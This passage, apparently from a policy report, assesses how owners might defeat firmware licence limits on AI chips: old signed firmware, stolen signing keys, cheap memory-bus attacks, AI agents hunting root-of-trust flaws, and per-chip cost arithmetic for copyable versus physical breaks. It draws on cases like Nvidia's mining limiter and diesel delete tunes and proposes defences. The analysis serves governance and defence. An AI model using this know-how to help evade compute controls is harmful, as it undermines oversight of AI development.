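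This protection depends on where the flaw is. If the flaw is in firmware that runs after the measurement, altering that firmware changes the key, and a regulator can notice. But a flaw in the permanent code that makes the measurement may let an attacker report the genuine fingerprint while running something else. Flaws in this code are therefore the most useful to an evader, and they are also the hardest for the manufacturer to repair.

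### Old versions and stolen keys

An owner can get around a firmware limit by running an old, flawed release that the manufacturer signed. Suppose a chip's rollback counter is at 6 when Nvidia discovers a serious flaw in version 7 of its firmware. Nvidia then publishes version 8. Once installed, version 8 raises the counter to 8, which permanently blocks version 7. But if the owner refuses the update, the counter stays at 6 and the chip can run version 7 indefinitely, because Nvidia's signature on it is still valid.

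Petrie therefore recommends testing each release thoroughly before signing it and having outside researchers attack the design, since a chip company may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about security. CNAS would go further and have a security module in the chip stop the chip from operating until the owner installed the current firmware. Compulsory updates would considerably shorten the time in which a flaw could be exploited, but they would not help if somebody used the flaw to disable the security module before the update arrived.

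Theft of the signing key would be much worse than a single flawed release. The thief could write any firmware, sign it as the manufacturer, and run it on every chip that accepts that key. An attacker wouldn't need to steal the key if an employee was willing to sign a false version or hide a weakness in a genuine one. Petrie raises both possibilities. The usual protection is to keep the key inside a dedicated device that signs files but never releases the key, and to require several people to approve each signature. This makes theft difficult, but the approvers could still miss something a colleague had put in the file.

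Nvidia's product brief for the H100 says the chip supports key revocation, which lets a manufacturer instruct chips to stop accepting a particular key. New chips could leave the factory with a new key, and compliant owners would install the change, but a thief who already had 10,000 chips would not.

An offline licence involves a second signing key, which belongs to the regulator. Anyone who stole it could issue licences to their own chips without changing the firmware, and the licences would pass every check in the chip. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or that a chip accept a licence signed by, for example, two-thirds of them. Under the two-thirds rule with three regulators, a thief would need keys from two separate organisations.

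### Physical attacks on protected servers

Even if the firmware has no mistakes, the owner can attack the hardware physically, measuring or disturbing it while it runs to learn a secret or make a check give the wrong answer. Designers can make this harder. For example, the open-source security chip OpenTitan rechecks some important values immediately after testing them. It also stores "true" and "false" as 1,849 and 468 instead of 1 and 0. These numbers differ in eight binary digits instead of one, so a small disturbance is much less likely to turn one into the other.

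*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that at least one attack of this kind is cheap, though such attacks used to be considered expensive. The team attacked the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors, which encrypt a customer's data in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. Earlier research had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools. By observing traffic between the processor and its memory, they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date.

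With that key, they could sign false statements about other machines. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it came from another. A customer who checked the attestation would have believed a job was running on protected Nvidia hardware, when the job had no such protection.

The finding is bad for confidential computing, but it doesn't show that an owner can remove a limit from an Nvidia chip. The team used a genuine Nvidia attestation from elsewhere and hid its origin with false evidence from the Intel processor. They did not replace Nvidia's firmware or extract a key from an Nvidia chip. A licensing office that accepted an attestation from any genuine Nvidia chip would be fooled in the same way as the customer. The office could avoid much of this problem by asking for a response from one particular chip on the register, because no other chip has the key needed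 to give it.

Chuang and colleagues suggest a similar defence, in which customers accept only listed processors that they know are in secure places. A register would provide the list, but inspectors would still have to make sure the places were secure.

This attack would probably also be harder on an H100. The team tapped memory modules that plug into the server, whereas the H100's main memory is sealed in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues say that opening such a package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Tee and Happel note that specialists have tools for extracting secrets from chips, including focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes, but nobody has published what it would cost to use them on thousands of H100s.

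AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its protected mode was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory.

This is a reasonable policy for a product whose buyers trust the company running the data centre, but a firmware limit is meant for data centres whose owners may be the attackers. A law that relied on today's chips to enforce such a limit would depend on protection that the manufacturers explicitly don't offer.

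### AI systems that search for flaws

AI has made flaws in this kind of code much easier to find. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to examine three open-source roots of trust, the parts of a chip or server that carry out secure boot and attestation. One of them, Caliptra, is intended for data-centre hardware, including AI chips, and was founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025).

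Some agents looked for flaws, one tried to reject their findings, and another wrote tests to demonstrate the flaws that remained. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown and relevant to security. A typical run cost between $8 and $180, depending on the model and the code.

Some of the 64 findings are the same bug from different runs, and others are missing precautions that would matter only in combination with a physical attack, so the total overstates the number of ways to replace firmware. The maintainers also disagreed about what to count. Two of them reviewed 56 findings from Mjolnir and simpler AI systems. One dismissed 15 and the other 32, mainly because the second reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could use the bug on its own. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects finish their repairs.

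Defenders already use the same system. Over four months it checked more than 800 proposed changes to three of these projects, so that maintainers could correct mistakes before release. This is an advantage for the manufacturer, which has the source code and can search for mistakes before anyone else.

The advantage shrinks after the chip is sold. When MacDonald and colleagues tested the system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra, it found 10 with one AI model and 17 with a stronger one. A manufacturer that scanned its code with the weaker model would have left bugs for someone with the stronger model to find. Firmware updates can fix some of these bugs, but the permanent start-up code of a chip made in 2026 will be the same in 2031, when attackers will presumably have much better AI.

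The agents in this study could read the source code, but an outsider can't read most of Nvidia's. That secrecy gives Nvidia some protection, though perhaps not much. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using AI agents to find real flaws in the firmware of commercial devices. Much of that firmware contained modified copies of public software, so the agents could study the public version and look for the same mistakes in the product. They were much less effective without public code to compare against, and people still had to set the requirements for validating their guesses.

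### The cost of a break for each chip

A rich owner can probably defeat the limit on one chip. Whether they can defeat it on enough chips for a large training run depends on how much of the work they have to repeat:

cost per chip = one-off cost ÷ number of chips + cost of the work on each chip

A break that can be copied is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to use on each further chip. Physical work may need little research once somebody has developed the method, but a technician has to repeat it on every device. Petrie makes the same distinction and considers cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips the most important to prevent.

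Suppose that a way to break the firmware protection costs $5 million to develop and nothing to copy, while a known physical method costs $5,000 per chip. Neither figure is an estimate for a real product.

| Chips | Copyable break, total | Copyable break, per chip | Physical work, total | Physical work, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 million | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $5 million | $5,000 | $5 million | $5,000 |
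| 10,000 | $5 million | $500 | $50 million | $5,000 |
| 32,000 | $5 million | $156 | $160 million | $5,000 |

The last row is the number of H100s that can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. For an owner with 100 chips, developing the break would cost more per chip than the $40,000 price of a leading chip. But that owner could buy a break somebody else had developed, perhaps for much less than $5 million, since the seller could also sell it to many other owners.

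For 10,000 chips priced at $400 million in total, the copyable break costs about 1 per cent of the hardware's price and the physical work 12.5 per cent. An owner whose chips would otherwise be useless would pay either, so price alone would not deter the physical work. It would still be slow. If a technician could treat two chips a day, a team of 20 would need 250 working days, and would have to start again with the next delivery. The copyable break might take a few days to install on all 10,000 chips.

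Physical work also damages some chips. If one in ten failed, the owner would lose $40 million of hardware and spend $50 million on the work, leaving 9,000 working chips at an extra cost of $10,000 each. If half failed, the extra cost would be $50,000 per working chip, more than the price of a new one. Tamper resistance, such as a sealed enclosure, can therefore be useful even if it is imperfect.

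A physical attack becomes copyable when chips share a secret. Extracting AMD's shared key from one processor, however difficult, was enough to attack all the others. If $1 million of laboratory work had to be done only once for 10,000 chips, it would cost $100 a chip. Designers should therefore make sure that nothing an attacker can learn from one chip helps them attack another. The H100's identity key meets this standard because it is different on each chip, so an owner who wanted to impersonate 10,000 registered chips would have to extract 10,000 keys.

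Even with unique keys, an attack that exploits a mistake in one chip's firmware can be reused on others. All H100s on the same firmware version run the same code, so they share any mistake in it.

### What different owners would do

Compliant owners would not remove the limit at any of these prices, so it would affect them mainly through the inconvenience of the measures that protect it. An urgent update means restarting thousands of chips, and in Petrie's simplest design a restart discards what remains of the current licence. Manufacturers would also have to avoid faulty updates, which could shut down an honest company's whole data centre.

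An owner who wants to replace the firmware secretly has to consider the risk of discovery as well as the cost. A software break that can be copied from chip to chip suits such an owner well, because it needs few people and leaves no marks on the hardware. The owner might also be able to reinstall the genuine firmware before an inspection. Physical tampering needs technicians, who could talk, and may leave damage that an inspector could see. Even after a perfect software break, the owner would have to keep requesting licences and passing attestation, because a registered chip that suddenly stopped doing so would attract attention.

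It would be simpler for owners to remove the limit and report the chips as broken, since nobody expects a broken chip to request a licence. Unless the registrar requires owners to hand in broken chips, a good defence in the firmware would do little more than encourage false failure reports.

Owners who openly defy the rules can refuse every update and keep an old firmware version indefinitely. They might also spend more than the price of a chip to make one work. For example, a government that can't legally buy AI chips might spend well over $40,000 per chip.

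The limit would still delay such a government. With 18-day licences and no spare licences, seized chips would stop within 18 days. If its engineers then took two years to find a break they could copy from chip to chip, chips with a five-year useful life would have lost about 40 per cent of it, and rivals would have moved on to better hardware. That loss could make the chips less attractive to seize. But if the government had started its research years earlier on a few legally bought chips, and kept the break secret until it needed it, it could have the whole cluster running again within days.

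## What owners did to other devices with locked firmware

No government has yet required a firmware limit on AI chips, so nobody knows how long one would last. But manufacturers and regulators have put similar limits on graphics cards, diesel trucks, lorries, drones and game consoles, and many owners wanted them removed.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest case is Nvidia's own GeForce RTX 3060, a $329 graphics card for video games that went on sale in February 2021 with a limit on mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned Ethereum by repeating one calculation as fast as possible, and they were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia's system roughly halved the card's speed when it detected signs of this calculation, but games ran normally. Notebookcheck reports speeds of 25 million calculations per second with the limit and 45 to 50 million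 without it.

Nvidia told reporters that the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. The driver, a program on the computer, had to complete a "secure handshake" with the chip and the card's firmware. Nvidia's signature protected both the driver and the firmware from editing.

The limit lasted only a few weeks. Every earlier driver for the card had included it, but in March Nvidia gave software developers and volunteer Windows testers a new driver containing code meant for internal use, which turned the limit off in some configurations. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake because the card accepted the driver Nvidia had signed, the driver had no expiry date, and people had already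 copied it by the time Nvidia withdrew it.

Large mining businesses gained less from the mistake than hobbyists did. The driver was for Windows, but industrial miners preferred Linux, and at least one other check still worked. That check measured the width of the connection between the card and the computer, which is usually narrow when a miner attaches many cards to one machine.

Nvidia restored the limit with a new driver that spring. XDA Developers' *NVIDIA’s new GeForce drivers reinstate Ethereum cryptocurrency mining limit* reports that RTX 3060 cards shipped after mid-May would need that version or a later one, and that Nvidia had probably blown one or two eFuses in the new cards. eFuses are the same one-way memory that rollback protection uses. Owners of cards Nvidia had already sold could keep the faulty driver.

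Makers of mining software then worked on bypassing the limit itself, and by August 2021 they had raised restricted cards to about 70 per cent of normal speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a large mining-software company, released a program that reached full speed on nearly every restricted card in the series, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. An independent test of one expensive model measured 117 million calculations per second, compared with 85–88 million before (PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). Some owners of other models reported no improvement.

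A third version of the limiter held two newer models to about half speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. NiceHash had raised them to 90 per cent of full speed by 19 May, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

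Most of the limit's effect was gone within 15 months, and the workaround could be copied like any other download. Nobody appears to have counted how many cards used it. Miners risked nothing by using it, because mining was legal and no inspector would check their cards.

Owners also had a financial incentive to remove the limit. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 made a profit of about $5 a day. If the limit halved that, removing it was worth roughly $900 a year, nearly three times the card's list price.

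The case mainly weakens the argument for limits that try to recognise a forbidden kind of work. NiceHash's unlock was ordinary mining software that stopped the card from treating the work as mining, so miners didn't have to forge Nvidia's signature or install new firmware. An offline licence of the kind Petrie designed stops every kind of work when it runs out, so disguising the work wouldn't help. But a release like the March driver would be just as damaging to a licence. If Nvidia signed a version of its firmware with the licence check turned off for internal testing, and a copy leaked, every chip that still accepted that version could run without a licence.

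### Emission controls on diesel trucks

American diesel pickup trucks have filters, catalysts and engine software that reduce pollution. The Clean Air Act prohibits removing them, but some owners do it anyway to avoid maintenance costs, gain power or improve fuel economy.

Truck owners who remove emissions equipment usually buy software called a delete tune, which reprograms the engine to run without it. The software also suppresses the fault codes and the "check engine" light, so the truck's diagnostic system reports no problem even if the owner has replaced the whole exhaust system with a hollow pipe.

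The best figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the law. Its *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners removed all the emission controls from 557,478 pickups between 2009 and 2019. That was about 15 per cent of the diesel pickups of that size built with such controls. In North Dakota the share was about 26 per cent. About half of the trucks were no more than three years old.

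The EPA estimated this number from sales records for 45 lines of delete tunes, assuming that each tune sold meant one altered truck. The records covered 352,109 sales directly. For the rest, investigators estimated what share of a product's market a distributor's records represented, choosing 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and scaled up the sales to match. They left out 12 other product lines for lack of data, as well as every truck whose owner had altered the software but kept the equipment.

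The EPA says this figure covers only the tampering its investigators came across and does not estimate how common tampering is nationally. The omissions suggest that the true number was higher. An enforcement official guessed that as many as 40 per cent of all diesel trucks could have been tampered with. EPA (2023) repeated this guess in a podcast but gave no calculation to support it.

The assumption of one truck per sale is reasonable because sellers locked each copy of a delete tune to the identity number of a single truck. The tune is a file that buyers could otherwise have shared easily, so sellers who made a living by defeating one software lock relied on another to protect their income. Their lock seems to have worked well enough for the EPA to base its count on it, perhaps because few customers wanted to spend weeks breaking it to avoid buying a second copy.

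Owners bought from a limited number of sellers, so the EPA mostly pursued those sellers. By late 2020 it had settled more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. The maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each device sold and $48,192 for each vehicle that a manufacturer or dealer altered. The agency's count stops in 2019, so it can't show whether these cases reduced tampering.

In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of these devices, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order affected more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. The department adopted an argument from a convicted repair-shop owner's appeal that altering a truck's diagnostic software can't be a crime because the law doesn't require anyone to maintain it. EPA lawyers disagreed.

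In March a court ended one convicted seller's probation and cancelled its unpaid fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm which represented the seller. President Trump has pardoned at least four diesel mechanics or shop owners since November 2025. Civil penalties of up to $45,268 per altered engine remain (Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting*).

A law on AI chips could avoid the legal problem by stating plainly that the limiting software is a part the owner must maintain and that removing it is a crime, though better drafting would not have prevented the pardons.

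#### When the engine slows itself down

Newer diesel engines also contain a limit that closely resembles a chip licence. They need a fluid that helps remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. If the fluid runs out, or the engine's software detects a fault or tampering, the software reduces the engine's power until somebody fixes the problem. Similarly, RAND's proposed chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed without a valid licence.

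However, when a sensor fails, the software slows even an honest owner's truck. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska described a driver whose truck shut down in a blizzard on a 400-mile road with one petrol station (Alaska Native News' *EPW Committee Advances Sullivan’s Cold Weather Diesel Reliability Act*). A Senate committee has approved Sullivan's bill to prevent shutdowns caused by the cold.

In July 2026, the EPA went further and proposed ending these slowdowns entirely. The engine would instead sound a 90-second warning, repeated every hour once the tank had been empty for an hour, according to DieselNet. EPA (2026) estimated that truckers would save $12 billion from its wider package of changes.

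Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which calls the slowdowns the main way to ensure compliance and argues that ending them will encourage tampering. It calculates that if 2 per cent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, they would emit 2.4 to 4.3 million extra tons of nitrogen oxides by 2055.

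The groups are probably right that an hourly warning is a poor substitute for a loss of power. But truckers had a real grievance, and it gave politicians a reason to remove the limit for everyone, including owners who just didn't want to buy the fluid. A chip regulator could lose its limit the same way if a licensing fault stopped a hospital's computers. That is a good reason to provide generous spare licences and decide appeals quickly, even though both give a dishonest owner more time.

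### Tachographs in European lorries

A tachograph records a lorry driver's hours at the wheel so that the police can enforce limits on them, but it doesn't restrict the lorry. It is a closer match for the meters and attestations that a chip regulator would rely on, because it sits in the owner's vehicle and produces evidence against the owner. Haulage companies have a reason to falsify its records, since wages are 30 to 40 per cent of their costs.

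The original device recorded on a paper disc. Since May 2006, new European lorries have had to carry a digital version with encryption and a personal card for each driver. Fraud continued, and measurements of how common it is vary about a hundredfold.

| Checks | Share with fraud or manipulation | What inspectors counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, paper tachographs | 7% | Frauds and attempted frauds |
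| 2007–08, European Union | 3% | Manipulation and misuse, including of drivers' cards |
| Britain, reported in 2011 | 10–20% | Fraud or manipulation |
| Dutch inspectorate | 5–30% | Manipulation |
| February 2021, police operation across Europe | 0.24% | Manipulation of digital tachographs |

The 2002 figure comes from Camera di Commercio's *The tachograph*, and the next two from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). The last row is calculated from ROADPOL (2021), a network of traffic police whose officers found 796 manipulated devices in about 329,000 trucks and buses. Four months earlier, they had found 321 in about 206,000 trucks, or 0.16 per cent.

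The rates differ partly because some inspectors stop lorries they already suspect, which overstates the problem on the roads as a whole. Inspectors also differ in how well they detect cheating. A Dutch inspector quoted in trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation* says the success rate rises to about 30 per cent once inspectors understand the latest method, and falls again when a new one appears. A low rate may therefore mean that few owners are cheating or that inspectors can't recognise how they do it. The same would be true if a chip regulator found no altered firmware.

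Many people cheated the tachograph without attacking its encryption. In the Commission's assessment, police organisations attributed about 30 per cent of tachograph offences to magnets and other devices that disturbed the signal from the lorry's motion sensor, so the tachograph recorded and signed a false measurement. Another 40 per cent involved drivers' cards. Some drivers reported a card lost to obtain a second one, and others borrowed a colleague's.

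Approved workshops, which install and seal the devices, were another weakness. When governments chose workshops for the digital version, they tried to exclude those with a history of fraud, an estimated 30 per cent of the old network. Some haulage companies owned the workshop that was supposed to check their lorries. The Netherlands responded by having inspectors sometimes ask for a second calibration immediately after the first and compare the two. Private auditors of AI chips could face the same temptations, since the owner would probably be paying them.

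Regulators have redesigned the digital tachograph repeatedly. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) lists two generations with five versions between them. The latest design, compulsory in new vehicles since December 2025, uses authenticated satellite signals (Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026)). Regulators also make lorries on international routes replace old devices. Those with the first version of the "smart" tachograph had to do so by 18 August 2025, according to EU Reporter. Nvidia couldn't make owners replace the graphics cards it had already sold.

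The redesigns have not ended the cheating. In 2026 French police stopped a lorry that had travelled 634 km while its tachograph showed 301 (trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301*). Police caught the driver by comparing the tachograph's record with the distance the lorry had covered, and the driver admitted using a remote control to hide driving time. Dutch inspectors began a similar check on a small scale in 2019, comparing tachograph data with other information about the company. Officials could check AI chips against a site's electricity use. If the chips had supposedly run out of licences but the site's power use had not fallen, officials could detect the tampering without knowing how the owner had altered the firmware.

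Penalties for tampering with tachographs have become tougher, though they once varied widely between countries. In 2011 the Commission found that fines for the most serious offences ranged from €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Germany and three other countries. By comparison, Dutch inspectors estimated that altering a tachograph cost about €3,000. Tampering can now bring up to a year in prison in France and, since August 2026, in Sweden, where the law also covers people who make or sell devices for tampering.

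The capacity to catch tachograph offenders has shrunk. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024) reports that the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 in 2019–20 to 17,081 in 2021–22, and the number of analysis kits from 13,031 to 8,336. Recorded offences involving tachographs rose from roughly 200,000 to 360,000 over the same period.

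The United States has had a different problem with its electronic driving logs, which many companies make. The government removed 121 models from its approved list after an investigation into falsified records, according to Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown*. Investigators found that some haulage companies could phone a support line and have driving time erased while the lorry was still moving. Locked firmware can't stop an owner from getting around the rules if the company that controls it will make changes on request. Nvidia has too much to lose to run such a support line, but a smaller chip company trying to win Nvidia's customers might be less careful.

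### The drone maker that dropped its own limits

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to build a map of restricted areas into its firmware. If the drone's satellite receiver placed it near an airport or a prison, the drone would not take off or would stop at the boundary. Pilots who had the authorities' approval to fly there still had to ask DJI to unlock the area, which annoyed commercial pilots because it could keep them from working.

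The limits on DJI's drones held for a few years. By 2017 users were sharing ways to change the drones' hidden settings, and small businesses were selling modified software. A change that worked on one drone worked on every drone with the same firmware, so others could copy it. DJI fixed the flaws in updates and withdrew older versions, but owners of altered drones didn't have to install the updates. Nobody has published a reliable count of altered drones.

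In January 2025 DJI ended most of these restrictions in the United States. Its drones now show a warning that the pilot can dismiss. The company argued that pilots are responsible for where they fly, and that officials could now identify drones themselves through Remote ID, the radio signal that many owners turned out not to broadcast. DJI could make this change without anyone's permission because American law had never required it to block flights.

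The lesson for AI chips is that a manufacturer that voluntarily adds a limit to please a government may remove it when the political mood or its legal advice changes. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches, so a regulator would need a legal duty that still binds the company if its policy changes.

### Two game consoles

Console makers lock their consoles to run only approved games, which earn them much of their money. Two groups of owners want the lock removed: hobbyists, who want to run their own programs, and pirates, who want to play games without paying.

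The Nintendo Switch, which went on sale in 2017, uses a processor made by Nvidia. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the processor's permanent start-up code, which Nintendo couldn't fix in consoles it had already sold. Exploiting the flaw required physical access to the console, but the same method worked on all of the early consoles and cost almost nothing.

Nintendo corrected the flaw in newly made consoles. To break the lock on these, owners had to open the console and fit an extra chip, which takes skill and can ruin the machine. The break now required physical work on each device instead of a method that could be copied, which is about the best a manufacturer can hope for once a flaw in permanent code is public. Nintendo also bans altered consoles from its online services, and American prosecutors won a prison sentence for a member of a group that sold modification devices. The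 bans work rather like the blocking of unregistered phones, because they give owners who want to play online a reason to leave the lock alone.

Microsoft's Xbox One did much better. In the ten years after it went on sale in 2013, no method of playing pirated games on it came into general use. Microsoft designed it expecting owners to attack the hardware. The console kept its most important secrets inside the main processor and ran software in separate compartments, so that a flaw in a game or an app didn't expose the whole machine.

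People also had less reason to attack the Xbox One. Microsoft let anyone run their own programs in a developer mode for a small fee, and most of the console's games were available on ordinary PCs. This removed the motive for many hobbyists, who tend to do the difficult early research that pirates later exploit. It is impossible to say how much of the console's security was due to its engineering and how much to the developer mode.

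Regulators could copy both. An AI chip could have a legal mode for repairs and security research that is too slow for large training runs. Researchers could then do their work without breaking the licence.

### Whether AI chips would do better

| Device | Who wanted the limit gone | How long it held | Was the break copyable? | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Cryptocurrency miners | Weeks on one model, about 15 months on most | Yes | Unknown |
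| Diesel emission controls | Truck owners | Owners removed them throughout 2009–2019 | Yes, but sellers locked each copy to one truck | About 15% of pickups |
| Digital tachographs | Haulage companies and drivers | Less than five years | Partly, because someone has to fit a device | 0.24% to 30% of vehicles checked |
| DJI's flight limits | Hobby and commercial pilots | A few years | Yes | Unknown |
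| Nintendo Switch | Hobbyists and pirates | About a year | Yes, on early consoles | Unknown |
| Xbox One | Hobbyists and pirates | At least ten years | No break in general use | Presumably very few |

Judging by this table, a firmware limit on AI chips might last a year or two. That estimate is uncertain because AI chips differ from these devices in some ways that would make a limit last longer and in others that would make it fail sooner.

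Mass-market devices attract many attackers. If 10,000 hobbyists each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a break in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Few hobbyists can afford a $40,000 chip to experiment on. But if 20 well-funded laboratories each had a one-in-ten chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and real attackers learn from one another, but they show that having few attackers reduces the risk only modestly if each is skilled. Hobbyists' discoveries about Nvidia's cheap gaming cards could also help the laboratories break its data-centre chips.

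Owners also stand to gain much more per device by defeating a limit on AI chips. Removing the mining limit was worth about $900 a year per card. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, unlocking one that would otherwise stand idle is worth about $17,500 a year, and unlocking 10,000 is worth $175 million a year. The owner of a large idle cluster could therefore afford a very good team of engineers to defeat the limit, while hiring a team to defeat the emission controls on one pickup would make no sense.

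Most owners of AI chips, however, have more to lose. A truck owner with a delete tune faced a fine of a few thousand dollars and was unlikely to be caught. Amazon or Microsoft would risk criminal charges and the loss of government contracts and new chips, to escape a limit it could probably satisfy by applying for a licence. Hundreds of employees might also find out about the tampering. The limit would hardly need to be secure to deter these companies, so the truck and tachograph figures are a poor guide to their behaviour.

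The figures are a better guide to smaller cloud companies under financial pressure. Like hauliers, these companies compete on price and can be undercut by a rival that cheats. They might not develop a way to break the firmware lock themselves, but they could buy one if somebody sold it. Going after sellers would then be worthwhile, as it was with delete tunes, provided the law could reach them.

None of the six cases involved an owner who could openly defy the authorities. A government with seized chips would have more money than any of those owners and no need to hide its engineers, so the table probably overstates how well firmware locks would hold against it. Most of the breaks in the table also came before AI agents could search firmware for flaws cheaply.

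The table makes locked firmware look worse than it is, because people write about the locks that fail. Reporters covered the driver Nvidia released by mistake within days, for example. Many industrial machines, payment terminals and network devices contain signed firmware that nobody has publicly defeated. Some of these locks are good and others have never had a serious attacker, so it is hard to work out a fair failure rate. That would require a list of devices whose owners had a strong reason to remove a limit, drawn up before anyone knew which limits had failed, and then several years of following every device on it.

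NiceHash announced its success because it wanted customers, and the researchers who found the Switch's flaw wanted it known. A company or government that had learned to run AI chips without a licence would have strong reasons to keep that secret, because disclosure would let the manufacturer fix its next chips and help officials detect the practice. A lack of public reports therefore would not show that no such break existed.

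## Adding physical protection, and dealing with chips already sold

A firmware limit depends on a few checks in one small part of the chip, and an owner with the right equipment can try to disrupt them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of briefly disturbing the power supply just as the chip checks a signature. A chip with no defence against this may accept unsigned firmware.

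Two designs from 2025 would add hardware. One spreads the check over the whole chip, and the other seals the chip inside a protective enclosure.

### Thousands of off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each AI chip. Every block would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. Each would work as follows:

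1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
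5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip again.

This works like an offline licence, except that the owner has to satisfy thousands of separate checks. The blocks in the main design also store only a public key, so they hold no secrets for an attacker to extract.

The blocks would be small. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The random numbers would require more data than Petrie suggests. If each block sent a 16-byte number, 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes per renewal, while the paper's figure of 10 kilobytes would cover only about 600 blocks.

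To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. One possible tool is a focused ion beam, which edits circuits at microscopic scale. If a technician could disable one block with it in ten minutes, disabling five thousand would take about five weeks of continuous work for each chip. The ten-minute figure is invented, and the real time may be longer, because Petrie says the most common of these tools are too coarse for the smallest features of current AI chips.

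This arithmetic holds only if the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. If they all share a design mistake, one attack could defeat every block in every chip. Petrie would therefore mix several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the regulator a copy. Each monthly licence has to contain 50 of those bits, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits, so forging the next licence would mean guessing about 25 bits. At one guess per second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

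Ansari points out another weakness: the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single barrier around them. An auditor would also have to confirm that no useful calculation could bypass the blocks.

This is still a paper design. Petrie did not build a chip, measure how much the blocks would slow it down, or test them against attackers. The area estimate is believable because the signature checker and the random number generator both come from earlier published circuits. Reliability is harder to judge. If one block in a million were faulty, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one, and the manufacturer would need a way to work around it.

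### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The other design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a separate guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

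This position would let the guarantee processor do much more than switch the chip on and off. It could encrypt the chip's data so that only approved chips could read it, or sign a receipt for the work the chip had done. If three chips contributed 2 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ operations to a model, their guarantee processors could combine the receipts and certify that the model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing anything else. An ordinary operation cap can't do this. But even a guarantee processor could not determine whether someone searching software for flaws meant to repair or exploit them.

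The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. A simple version only shows whether someone has tampered with it, which may be enough to deter an owner who wants to break the rules secretly. A more ambitious version has a fine wire mesh in its walls and a sensor with its own battery that constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. If somebody cuts the mesh, the sensor triggers a circuit that erases the secret keys or permanently disables the AI chip, so an owner who openly defied the rules would be left with a chip that doesn't work.

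Companies already sell small enclosures of this kind. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, though somebody broke an older IBM product. But these devices protect processors that handle secret keys, and an AI chip is much harder to enclose because it produces so much heat. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts.

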